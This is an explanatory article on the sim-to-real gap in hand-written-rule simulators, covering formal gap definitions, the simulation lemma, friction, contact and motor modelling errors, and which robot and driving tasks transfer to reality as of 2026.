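# The sim-to-real gap in simulators built from hand-written rules

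## What is a rule-based simulator, and what is the sim-to-real gap?

A simulator is a computer program that imitates how some part of the world changes over time. Engineers use simulators to train and test robots, self-driving cars and software agents, because a simulated crash harms nobody and a computer can run thousands of trials at once. In a rule-based simulator, people write the equations and rules that determine what happens next, including how a wheel grips the road, how a scene turns into camera pixels and when another driver brakes. These rules never match the world exactly, so a robot that walks well in simulation may fall over on a real floor, and a car that passes its simulated tests may fail on a real street. The term "sim-to-real gap" refers both to the difference between the simulated world and the real one and to the difference between a system's results in each.

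### The simulation loop

A simulator runs in a loop. It stores a state, which is a full description of the simulated world at one instant. For a robot, the state is where every part is and how fast it is moving. On each pass, the simulator applies its rules to the state and the robot's latest command to compute the state a moment later. It also computes an observation, which is what the robot's sensors would report. The robot uses that observation to choose its next command, and the loop repeats. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, call the resulting record a simulation trace, and AI systems learn from these traces.

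The physics engine MuJoCo is an example of a rule-based simulator. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter, each call to the main function first computes accelerations from the current positions, velocities and control signals, working out contacts, forces and sensor readings along the way. A numerical integrator then updates the state and advances the clock by one time step. MuJoCo is deterministic, so the same starting state and commands produce the same motion every time, which no real robot will do.

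A typical physical rule describes friction. A box on the floor stays still until the sideways push on it exceeds a certain fraction of the force pressing it down. People chose the form of this rule, and someone also has to supply the fraction, called the friction coefficient.

Simulated road users also need rules. In the driving simulator CARLA, a module called the Traffic Manager controls the other cars. Under the rules in an older edition of its documentation, a red or yellow light sets a "hazard" for any car it governs, and a planning stage accounts for the hazard when computing throttle and brake. Cars aim for 70 percent of the speed limit unless the user picks another value, and they choose a random direction at every junction. At junctions without lights, cars whose paths overlap go in order of arrival. CARLA's developers warn that priority at junctions does not follow traffic law,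 so a car already on a roundabout may give way to one trying to enter.

A learned simulator runs the same loop but replaces the hand-written rules with a model, often a neural network that generates video, trained on recordings to predict what happens next. WorldEval and WorldGym, two examples in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), test robots this way, using a video model that takes the robot's actions as input and generates what the camera would see. This leaves much less to build by hand, and in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) think it could leave a smaller gap because the model is learned from real data. They also list problems, including errors that compound over long predictions and poor generalisation to new environments. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), the output can look plausible and still break the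 laws of physics. A system that trains on it may learn to exploit those errors, a risk that *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) rates as worse than ordinary prediction error. So learned simulators have a sim-to-real gap too. Their mistakes about friction are also harder to fix, because a neural network has no single friction coefficient that an engineer can find and change, as a rule-based simulator does.

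### Defining the gap

An exact definition requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. For a walking robot, the state includes the angle and speed of every joint and the ground under its feet. The robot's observations are what its sensors deliver, such as joint angles and a camera image, and they leave out much of the state, such as how slippery the floor is. The policy is the procedure that chooses the robot's actions based on its observations. After each step the robot gets a reward, a number that encodes the task, such as one point for every step on which it is still upright. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number below one, so later rewards count for less.

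Aljalbout and colleagues treat the simulator and the real world as two versions of one decision problem and compare the versions piece by piece. Write T for the transition rule, which gives the probabilities of the next state when the robot takes action a in state s. Write O for the sensor model, which gives the probabilities of each observation in state s. Let D be any measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, with zero for perfect agreement. Then:

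dynamics gap = average of D( T_sim(· | s, a), T_real(· | s, a) ) over the states and actions that occur in reality

perception gap = average of D( O_sim(· | s), O_real(· | s) ) over the states that occur in reality

The dynamics gap is how wrong the simulator is about what happens next, and the perception gap is how wrong it is about what the sensors would report. Between them they make up most of the reality gap, the difference between the two environments. (Which states occur in reality depends on what the robot does there, a dependence that the notation leaves implicit.)

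The robot's score appears nowhere in those formulas. It enters with the performance gap. If J_sim(π) is the return that a policy π can expect in simulation, and J_real(π) the return it can expect in the real world, then:

performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Two policies in the same simulator can therefore have very different performance gaps. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, uses "reality gap" for discrepancies of every sort, from camera images to driving behaviour, without separating errors in the environment from errors in the score. The distinction is still useful, because a simulator can model the world almost correctly and produce a very inaccurate score, or the reverse.

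### How a small error becomes a large one, and a large one harmless

Small errors in a simulator can greatly distort its results when a task is long. The simulation lemma, a standard theorem of reinforcement learning, limits how much a policy's return can differ between two environments whose transition probabilities and rewards differ slightly. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the exact limit and shows that an environment with only two states can reach it.

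Small errors in a simulator can add up over many steps. Suppose the walking robot never falls in simulation once it is upright, but on the real floor it has a one percent chance of falling at each step and cannot get up again. With one point per upright step and a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in simulation and 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, in reality. An error of one percentage point in the chance of falling at each step makes the simulated return about twice the real one, because after a hundred steps the real robot has only a 37 percent chance of still standing.

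No pair of environments with the same rewards and a per-step error of this size can produce a bigger difference. For these numbers, the older form of the lemma gives a limit of 99 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing. Even the sharper limit guarantees little for a policy trained in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for a flawed simulator falls short of the best policy for the real world by at most twice the limit, which here allows a loss of nearly all of the possible 100.

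These are worst cases, and many real cases are nothing like them. If a simulator gets every colour and texture in a building wrong, but the robot steers only by a laser range finder, the reality gap is large but the performance gap may be close to zero. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator can't replicate the real world exactly and doesn't need to, because a policy that tolerates the differences will still work. They also report cases in which a less faithful model worked better. The robot's controller performed better when researchers chose the simulator's physical settings for good control than when they used the most likely estimate of those settings.

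A robot can have a small performance gap and still perform badly. If it lies motionless on the floor, it earns zero return in both simulation and reality, so its gap is zero. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising the performance gap, and taken literally, their formula would accept this robot. People want a high return in the real world, and the performance gap measures how well the simulated return estimates it.

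### Training, testing and the two ways a test misleads

How much the sim-to-real gap matters depends on what the simulator is for. In training, a learning algorithm runs the loop repeatedly and adjusts the policy towards a higher return. An inaccurate simulated score is acceptable if the resulting policy works on the real machine. For example, policies trained in imperfect simulators have beaten human champions at drone racing.

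In testing, the policy stays fixed and the simulator is used to score it. Developers of self-driving cars have strong reasons to test in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing with statistical confidence that a car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road, and a change in the software can require new evidence. Many of the simulated tests are closed-loop, which means the car's own steering and braking change what it observes next. An open-loop test runs the system on a fixed recording, so its actions don't affect what it observes.

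A simulated test is of little use unless its results agree with real ones, and how to achieve that agreement is an open question, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. The accuracy a simulator needs also depends on the test. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of practitioners at several companies, found that they judge a simulator by its purpose. A simulator that is adequate for testing how a car plans its path may be unsuitable for testing how the car perceives the road.

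A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world creates what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but would fail on the road. For example, a driving system that enters CARLA's roundabouts without waiting might do well because the other cars give way to it, and then cause a collision in a real city. The opposite error is a false alarm, a failure in simulation that does not recur in reality. Engineers then waste time looking for a defect in the car when the defect is in the simulator.

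The performance gap is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show which of these errors has occurred. A simulated return that is 20 points too high gives the same gap as one that is 20 points too low. The direction matters a great deal for safety, because a false alarm leaves a recorded failure that someone can try to reproduce on a test track, while false confidence leaves no failure to investigate.

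### Brooks's warning and the Khepera experiments

Roboticists worried about the sim-to-real gap long before deep learning. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, Brooks (1991) saw "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Brooks argued that real sensing and actuation differ too much from the simulated kind, and that real dynamics are very hard to simulate. The warning mattered most to evolutionary robotics, in which a program generates many robot controllers, scores each one, and mutates and recombines the better ones over many generations. Scoring them all on physical robots takes a very long time, so the field needed simulators.

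In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tried to find out how good a simulator had to be. They built one for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They wrote its equations from elementary physics and control theory, and set the constants from measurements of the real robot. For each infrared sensor, the simulator traced ten rays and computed a reading that weakened with the square of the distance to whatever the rays hit. They evolved small neural networks in this simulator for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, then loaded the networks onto the real robot.

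The experimenters varied the noise, which is the random variation in sensors and motors. Some runs had no noise, some had the amount they had measured on the real robot, and some had double that. They did five runs for each task at each noise level, thirty in all, and scored out of ten how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour.

| Average match, out of 10 | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
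|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

These are the experimenters' own judgements on five runs each, so small differences mean little. Measured noise did best in both tasks, and the individual failures help explain why. Without noise, one network evolved to circle the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot hit things. Too much noise was also harmful. One light-seeking network from the double-noise runs, once it faced the lamp, moved forward only when random noise raised its sensor readings. The real robot's sensors were less noisy, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

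When the simulation included the measured noise, the best evolved controllers behaved almost identically in simulation and on the robot, so what Brooks had called a near certainty did not happen with this machine. But Jakobi and colleagues wrote that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate accurately than many other robots, and even so they had difficulty with interference between its infrared and ambient-light sensing. They expected the approach to become less feasible fairly quickly as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complex ways.

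## Why do hand-written rules depart from the real world?

Simulating a robot that climbs stairs or picks up tools takes many more rules than simulating the Khepera did, and each rule can be wrong in two ways. A parameter error is a wrong number in a rule that has the right form, such as a friction coefficient of 0.6 for a floor whose real coefficient is 0.8. A structural error means the rule has the wrong form or leaves out something that affects the result, so no choice of numbers makes it right in every situation. Better measurements fix a parameter error, but they may not even reveal a structural one, because a wrong number elsewhere can hide it.

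### How one good match can hide a missing delay

Suppose a car is travelling on a road with a tyre friction coefficient of 0.8. After the command to stop, 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes act. In that time the car covers 0.2 times its speed v, and from then on it slows at 0.8 times g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). Its stopping distance is

d = 0.2v + v² / (2 × 0.8 × g)

From 10 m/s that comes to 2.0 metres before the brakes act and 6.4 metres of braking, or 8.4 metres in all.

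Suppose an engineer writes a simulator whose braking rule, d = v² / (2μg), includes no delay, and has only one real stop to fit it to. Setting the friction coefficient μ to about 0.61 reproduces that stop, which took 8.4 metres from 10 m/s, but the rule then gives the wrong distance at other speeds.

| Starting speed | Real stop | Simulated, μ = 0.61 | Simulated, μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.6 m | 2.1 m | 1.6 m |
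| 10 m/s | 8.4 m | 8.4 m | 6.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 29.5 m | 33.5 m | 25.5 m |

In the simulator's rule, stopping distance depends only on the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. On the road, the distance covered during the delay before braking only doubles. The simulated stopping distance is therefore 4 metres too long at 20 m/s and half a metre too short at 5 m/s. The shortfall at 5 m/s is the more dangerous error. With an obstacle 2.3 metres ahead at that speed, the simulated car stops 20 centimetres short of it, while the real car hits it at about 2 m/s.

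The last column shows the results when the engineer measures the road separately and enters the true coefficient. The simulated car now stops too early at every speed. From 20 m/s it stops 4 metres too early, whereas with the false coefficient it stopped 4 metres too late. Near 10 m/s the true coefficient gives worse predictions than the false one, so tuning the simulator to match stopping distances there makes a correct coefficient wrong.

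Measuring stops at several speeds would reveal the problem. The engineer would need a coefficient of 0.49 to match the stop at 5 m/s, 0.61 at 10 m/s and 0.69 at 20 m/s. Real tyre friction does vary somewhat with speed, but such a steep rise in a supposed constant suggests that the rule is missing another effect. Once the engineer adds a delay term, accurate measurements of two stops at different speeds are enough to recover both the friction coefficient of 0.8 and the delay of 0.2 seconds. The same physical effect can therefore cause a structural error in a simulator whose rule has no term for it and a parameter error in one whose rule does.

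### Bodies and contact

Most robot simulators treat every body as perfectly rigid. In their survey of the gap's sources, Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real links bend and vibrate under load, and that real joints have damping, springiness and backlash (slight play between moving parts). A rigid-body rule has no stiffness to adjust, so its failure to reproduce a bending arm or a squashed sponge is a structural error. The mass and inertia of each part are parameters. Some parameters are hard to measure, and friction and stiffness drift as a robot wears and warms up.

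Contact is also hard to simulate because real materials deform where they touch, friction changes with sliding speed, and a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computing time, simulators replace this behavior with a few contact points, a simplified friction law, or small springs and dampers. The friction coefficient is a parameter, but having bodies touch at single points is a structural choice. If a simulator models two fingertips pinching a hammer by its handle, and each touches at one point, the hammer swings freely about the line between the fingers, however high the friction coefficient. A real fingertip flattens into a small patch, which resists twisting. An engineer can add a separate rule for twisting friction, but that rule adds another coefficient to set.

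Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FabricBench*, describe a case in cloth simulation that closely resembles the braking test. Some widely available cloth simulators have no true static friction. They smooth the friction rule in such a way that cloth in a gripper always slides a little, at a speed of

v = ε(1 − √(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the sideways load as a fraction of the maximum friction can bear, and ε is a small speed that sets the amount of smoothing. Cloth loaded to half the limit creeps at 29 percent of ε, and the creep stops only when the load is zero. To keep hold of a shirt, the user has to raise the friction coefficient μ above its real value. The fabric then clings too strongly when the gripper opens, because the hold of fabric wrapped around a fingertip grows with e^(μθ), where θ is the angle of wrap in radians. For half a turn, this factor is about 5 when μ is 0.5 and about 110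 when μ is 1.5.

Hu and colleagues recorded a movement that works on a real robot, in which two arms grasp a T-shirt, hold it and let it go. They replayed it 45 times in each of three existing simulator set-ups, and it failed every time. One set-up almost never gripped the shirt. The other two usually gripped and held it but never let go, because the fingers stayed embedded in the fabric. They then rewrote the contact rules to include true static friction and to check the whole surface of each small triangle of cloth, and the movement succeeded in all 45 trials.

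Many cloth simulators bypass friction and attach the fabric to the gripper when the fingers close near it. With that rule, one policy that Hu and colleagues tested lifted a piece of silk in 9 of 50 trials, compared with 19 of 50 under their contact rules, because the fabric sometimes came loose mid-grasp. They also removed the two-way exchange of forces between cloth and solid objects. In a task that required packing a snack into a bag and lifting the bag, the bag rose while the snack stayed on the table in all 20 runs. A success check that didn't test whether the snack rose would have counted 18 of those runs as successes.

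### Motors, delays and batteries

Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque instantly and exactly. A real motor takes time to build up torque, doesn't respond to very small commands and can change its output only at a limited rate. The policy's commands also pass through the manufacturer's firmware, which often has filters and protective limits that customers can't inspect. A rule for an ideal motor has no terms for these effects, so the resulting errors are structural. A more detailed rule represents some of the effects with parameters, such as a lag in milliseconds, but an engineer can only guess at the form of a hidden filter.

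Sensing, computing and sending messages also take time. A drone flying at 22 m/s covers 22 centimetres in ten milliseconds, so a simulator that delivers sensor readings instantly gives the policy a more up-to-date position than it will get on the real drone. As in the braking test, leaving out the delay is a structural error, while giving it the wrong length is a parameter error. Real messages also get lost. Some robots slow to a safe stop when they lose contact for long, and Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators almost never include this behaviour.

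Few simulators model the battery. The highest torque a motor can reach scales with the battery's voltage, and the voltage drops when the robot draws a lot of power, so the robot loses strength just when it accelerates hardest. If the voltage drops from 16.8 to 14 volts, the motor loses a sixth of its available torque. An engineer could cut the simulated torque limit by a sixth, but then the simulated robot would be too weak at the start of a manoeuvre, before the voltage drops. The size of the drop also depends on temperature, the battery's age and what the robot did a moment earlier. A fixed torque limit can't reproduce these changes, so any simulator that uses one has a structural error.

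### Time steps, sensor noise and people

A simulator advances in steps, while the world changes continuously. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, computes the speeds and forces at the start of a step and holds them constant until the end. For a weight that bounces on an ideal spring about 1.6 times a second, explicit Euler with 10-millisecond steps makes the bounce grow by 64 percent in one second, even though nothing else pushes the weight. With one-millisecond steps, the bounce grows by 5 percent, but the simulation takes ten times as much computation. Better integrators avoid most of this error. The user chooses the step length, so the error belongs with the parameter errors, though perfect physical measurements would not remove it.

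Choosing the right amount of sensor noise isn't always enough, although the measured amount worked well for the Khepera. Many simulators add Gaussian noise, drawing each reading's error from a bell curve of fixed width, usually independently of the error before. Averaging 100 such readings cuts a typical error of one centimetre to one millimetre. Real errors often persist from one reading to the next, because they depend on temperature, lighting, movement or the surface in view. A depth camera, for example, may lose the edge of an object in every frame. If a one-centimetre error stays the same through all 100 readings, the average is still a centimetre out. Widening the bell curve doesn't help, because independent errors still average away, so the assumption of independence is a structural problem.

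People are especially hard to write rules for. Simulated humans usually follow fixed movement patterns with a few basic reactions to the robot. An engineer can measure how fast people walk in a corridor and correct the simulated speed. But if the script makes everyone step aside for the robot, no parameter change will produce someone who stops to read a phone or tests whether the robot will brake. Scripted drivers have the same weakness.

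Some differences remain even when the equations and their numbers are correct. Turbulent air, for example, is chaotic, which means a tiny difference in the starting conditions soon produces a different flow, so a simulator would fail to reproduce a particular gust.

### How small errors grow

Kearns and Singh proved the original simulation lemma in 2002. They were designing a learning algorithm that builds its own model of an environment, and they needed to know when the model was accurate enough to plan with. Their lemma requires every transition probability to be correct to within roughly (ε / NTG)² to keep the error in the return to at most ε, where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter and G is the largest possible return over those steps. Halving the permitted error therefore requires probabilities about four times as accurate.

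A later form, which Lobel and Parr take as their starting point, has no N in it:

| V_real − V_sim | ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

V_real and V_sim are the returns that one policy can expect from the same state in the two environments. The discount factor is γ, and ε_R is the largest error in the reward. The symbol δ stands for the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated transition probabilities, which is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. (Lobel and Parr write the formula with ε_T, which is twice δ.)

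With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, no error in the rewards and a δ of 0.001, the highest possible return is again 100. At each step, the simulator assigns at most a thousandth of the probability to the wrong next states. A run sent to the wrong state can lose at most its entire remaining return of 100 points, so the expected loss is at most about 0.1 points per step. With this discount factor, about a hundred steps count, so the total loss is at most about 10 points. The formula gives 9.9, and Lobel and Parr's sharper version gives 9.0.

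The real loss reaches the worst case of 9.0 only if every misplaced run ends in a state that never earns anything again, such as when the walking robot falls and can't get up. If the robot falls with a probability of 0.001 per step but is standing again 20 steps later, the loss is less than 2 points out of 100. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out.

The lemma has a different weakness when applied to physics engines. The value of δ must cover the worst state, so it is large for a simulator that models an arm well as it moves through the air but poorly when it touches something. Worse, a deterministic engine such as MuJoCo puts all its probability on a single next state. The real robot will almost never land on exactly that state, so the total variation distance is 1 and the lemma rules out almost nothing, even if the predicted and real states differ very slightly.

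Lobel and Parr mention related work that applies when similar states lead to similar next states, so one can track how far apart two motions drift. Suppose a simulator adds one millimetre of position error at every step. If the robot's motion shrinks existing errors by 5 percent per step, the total never exceeds 2 centimetres. If it enlarges them by 5 percent per step, the total reaches 2.6 metres after a hundred steps. A controller that keeps measuring and correcting the robot's position tends to shrink errors, which is one reason some skills transfer despite many wrong rules.

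### Why a floor is easier to model than a hammer

Walking is a standard example of a skill that transfers from simulation to the real world. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and says it ran the result on the real robot "with no tweaks or changes". Lee contrasts this with hammering a nail and quotes Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, as explaining that "the floor doesn't do anything."

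A floor doesn't move, so the simulator only needs its shape, stiffness and friction. Even a large error in friction may not affect walking, because friction only has to be high enough to keep the foot from slipping. A foot that pushes sideways with 0.3 times the force pressing it down stays in place whether the floor's friction coefficient is 0.5 or 0.9. Each step also makes a new contact, and the robot constantly measures its own joints, so it can correct a bad step with the next one.

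A hammer's motion depends on several contacts at once. Most of its weight is well away from the hand, so it tends to twist in the grip. When several fingers share the load, the laws of rigid bodies generally don't determine how much each finger carries. That depends on how the fingertips and the handle deform, which a rigid-body simulator leaves out. When the hammer hits the nail, the impact travels back up the handle. If the handle slips by a few degrees, the next blow starts from a different grip, so errors carry over from one blow to the next.

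The numbers for the hammer are also harder to get. Engineers know their own robot's masses and dimensions from its design, but every new tool has its own weight, balance and surface. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact state uncertain. Giving the object a small push can provide some of the missing information.

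Machado's rule has exceptions, since loose gravel moves underfoot and a wet patch can lower friction below the threshold. The rule also predicts more trouble with anything that bends, and Lee's list of difficult objects includes a rope, a balloon and a half-full glass of wine.

### Which robot tasks transfer as of 2026

Four-legged robots that learned in simulation now walk very reliably over difficult ground, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. Racing drones do at least as well. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation and flew it on a real track against the clock. It completed all 13 trials, and its best time over three laps was 16.065 seconds, compared with a five-time Swiss champion's best of 17.109 seconds on the same track. A drone in flight touches only air, and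 in these trials cameras around the hall tracked its position for it.

When a drone relies on onboard sensors, sensing becomes the weak point. In *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), a drone with one onboard camera and motion sensors beat three human world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It kept flying even though the forces on it differed substantially from the nominal physical model, sometimes by more than 30 percent. Real lap times closely matched simulated ones, but crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not accurately model the drone's errors in estimating its position from images.

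The training method also affects the gap. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), two policies never crashed in simulation, but both sometimes failed in reality. The real and simulated speeds of the policy trained by racing against opponents differed by an average of 0.43 m/s, compared with 0.76 m/s for the other policy.

Humanoids that walk and handle objects are less reliable. In *SUGAR* (2026), a humanoid trained in simulation succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at pushing a box, 7 at carrying one and 9 at sitting on a chair. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 31 to 83 percent, so these scores are weak evidence of which tasks are harder.

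A policy trained in simulation may score low on a real robot because the task is hard, so a low score doesn't prove that the simulator is at fault. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared two versions of a humanoid's policy, one trained on 100 simulated demonstrations and one on 100 real ones. On the real robot, the first completed 43.3 percent of full tasks and the second 46.7 percent. Because the scores were so close, the tasks were probably just hard. When the robot, tables and objects were moved to new positions, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the one trained on 100 real demonstrations.

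The evidence on grasping and placing is mixed. In *Scalable Dexterous Robot Learning with AR-based Remote Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), a robot hand grasped real bottles nearly as well as simulated ones but did worse with a soft ball and a drill. The simulator represented their shapes only coarsely and did not properly model how the ball's surface deforms. *AffordSim* (2026) reports much lower scores on a real arm. Its best simulation-trained policy averaged 25 percent, with up to 40 percent for placing objects, 30 percent for pouring and 10 percent for hanging a mug on a rack. The same tasks were the hard ones in simulation, which again suggests that the policy was weak to begin with.

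The clearest evidence comes from experiments that report both simulated and real-world scores for the same controller. *RESET* (2026) ran fixed control programs for up to eight tasks on four robots, and Hu and colleagues ran one type of policy on six fabric tasks.

| Robot or task | Simulated success | Real success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | 97% | 91% | *RESET* |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% | *RESET* |
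| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% | *RESET* |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 84% | 33% | *RESET* |
| Pack a snack in a bag | 92% | 85% | Hu and colleagues |
| Lift silk | 98% | 70% | Hu and colleagues |
| Flatten silk | 86% | 65% | Hu and colleagues |
| Flatten a T-shirt | 82% | 55% | Hu and colleagues |
| Carry a bag | 66% | 50% | Hu and colleagues |
| Fold a T-shirt | 36% | 35% | Hu and colleagues |

The three robots with fixed bases scored between 1 and 6 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, while the humanoid scored 51 points lower. The humanoid attempted only four of the tasks, but both of its scores cover the same four. The size of the gap evidently depends on the robot as much as on the task.

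In assembly, the gap grows as the parts fit more tightly. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot hand trained in simulation inserted a real part in 10 of 10 attempts with a clearance of 10 millimetres, 9 of 10 with 2 millimetres and 6 of 10 with half a millimetre. Most failures came in the final moments of contact. In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) chose ten assembly tasks on which simulation-trained policies succeeded more than 99 percent of the time in simulation. On the real robot, the same policies reached only a moderate success rate. They put the best results of this approach at about 80 percent, while factories typically need 95 percent or more. Half an hour of extra learning on the real robot raised the rate to between 95 and 100 percent.

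Training in simulation alone can reach that level too. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on a simulated hexagonal peg, and it succeeded in 95.0 percent of attempts at eight real insertion tasks it had not been trained on. Other policies from the same project handled clearances as small as 0.02 millimetres. The policies receive the force on the robot's fingertips, so when a part catches on the rim of a hole, they can use that force to guide it in. The simulation-trained policies in SPARR received only positions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Guo and colleagues deliberately gave their robot hole positions with errors of up to a millimetre in each direction, while Ma and colleagues calibrated each hole's position by guiding the robot there by hand. Still, the result fits the pattern of the drones and the walking robots, where frequent feedback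 makes up for inaccurate rules.

*Deformable objects.* *SimWeaver* (2026), by many of the researchers behind FabricBench, reports real success rates between 82.6 and 100 percent on five tasks with garments, silk and plastic bags, after training only in simulation. The robot folded a real T-shirt in 21 of 23 attempts, although Lee names this as a task that nobody can replicate well enough in a training environment. The policy in FabricBench succeeded in only 7 of 20 attempts, but it had done no better in simulation, so the simulated cloth alone can't explain its difficulty with folding. Its sim-to-real gap was much wider for lifting silk, where the robot has to hold a thin, slippery fabric by friction.

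## What can a system learn in a simulator that is false outside it?

A policy in training receives observations and rewards but has no access to the simulator's rules, and the learning algorithm keeps whatever raises the return. If a difference between two situations never affects the return in simulation, the policy may ignore it, even if it matters a great deal in the real world. The policy may also learn to rely on a pattern that holds in every simulated run but nowhere else. Both problems can occur even when the simulator's equations are correct.

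### When two situations can safely count as one

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, defines an abstraction as a function φ that maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a decision problem. The function merges two states when it maps both to the same abstract state, and a policy that receives only φ(s) has to treat them alike. A person can write such a function, for example one that removes the colour from a camera image, or a neural network can learn one. If the network's inner layers compute the same values for two different images, it has in effect merged them.

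Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, give an exact condition under which merging does no harm. Any two merged states s₁ and s₂ must satisfy, for every action a:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

T(s̄ | s₁, a) = T(s̄ | s₂, a) for every group s̄ of merged states

The first line requires equal rewards. In the second, T(s̄ | s, a) is the total probability of landing in the group s̄. The two states may lead to different next states, as long as the abstraction merges those too. For a robot that has to cross a room, two states that differ only in the colour of the walls meet the condition.

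The best policy for the merged problem is then also the best for the original one, a result that Walsh and colleagues restate from their 2006 work. Merging states that share only the same best action doesn't guarantee this. Suppose braking is the best action in two states, but the car stops safely from one and crashes from the other. Braking is still right in both after a merge, but an algorithm that plans with the merged states gives them a single value, so its plan can't reflect the need to slow down earlier to avoid the second state.

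An approximate version of the condition lets rewards and probabilities differ by a small amount ε. If the problem is fully known, planning with the merged states still gives a nearly optimal policy. Starre and colleagues point out that learning from experience is less reliable, because the learner can't distinguish the merged states. If a car treats wet and dry roads as the same state, its recorded stopping distances mix the two, and the proportions change whenever the policy starts to choose different roads.

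### A merge that is valid only in the simulator

The condition uses the simulator's rewards and transition probabilities during training and the real world's afterwards, so a merge can be valid in one and invalid in the other.

Suppose a car's state consists of its speed, its distance from an obstacle and the road's friction coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.8 in every simulated run, a policy can ignore it without losing reward. At that friction, the car stops from 10 m/s in 6.4 metres if the brakes act immediately, so a policy that gets more reward for arriving sooner might learn to start braking 7 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, the same stop takes 12.7 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s.

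The simulator in this example represents its road correctly. Its friction coefficient of 0.8 is correct for that road when dry, and measuring it more precisely would change nothing.

A policy that ignores friction and always starts braking 13 metres away stops in time on both roads. But training on a dry road gives no reward for the extra six metres and penalises the delay. A car could also estimate friction by braking hard for a moment, well before any obstacle, and measuring its deceleration, which reaches 7.8 m/s² on the dry road and only 3.9 m/s² on the wet one. Training discourages this test too, because in the simulator it takes time and always gives the same result.

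Sometimes designers deliberately build a simulator that treats different real situations as the same. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) describes a simulator that represents a two-legged robot only by its position and velocity, so a steady robot and an unsteady one can look identical even though they need different actions.

### Variables that never change

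Training in many simulated worlds helps only if the worlds differ in the right respects. A thousand simulated towns with different street plans but always dry roads provide no evidence that friction matters. Walsh and colleagues designed a procedure that solves several source problems, finds which variables matter in each, and keeps for new problems every variable that mattered in at least one source problem. They warn that the chosen variables may be insufficient if there are few source problems or the new problem is rare.

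Even without a simulator, a system can come to depend on conditions that stayed constant during training. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected results from evolutionary algorithms, describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a physical reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Its performance even dropped when Thompson disabled elements that had no connection to the main circuit.

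When a simulator uses an inaccurate value for a physical constant, the policy adapts to that wrong value. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reports that simulators often underestimate friction, so the motor commands a policy learns can be too weak to get a real robot moving.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies on two real machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained in a simulator with a single set of physical values, based on the manufacturer's figures, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained in simulators with varied physical values succeeded in most cases, so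 the machines could do the tasks. All the policies had trained with sensor noise, so noise alone was not enough here, although it had worked well for the Khepera.

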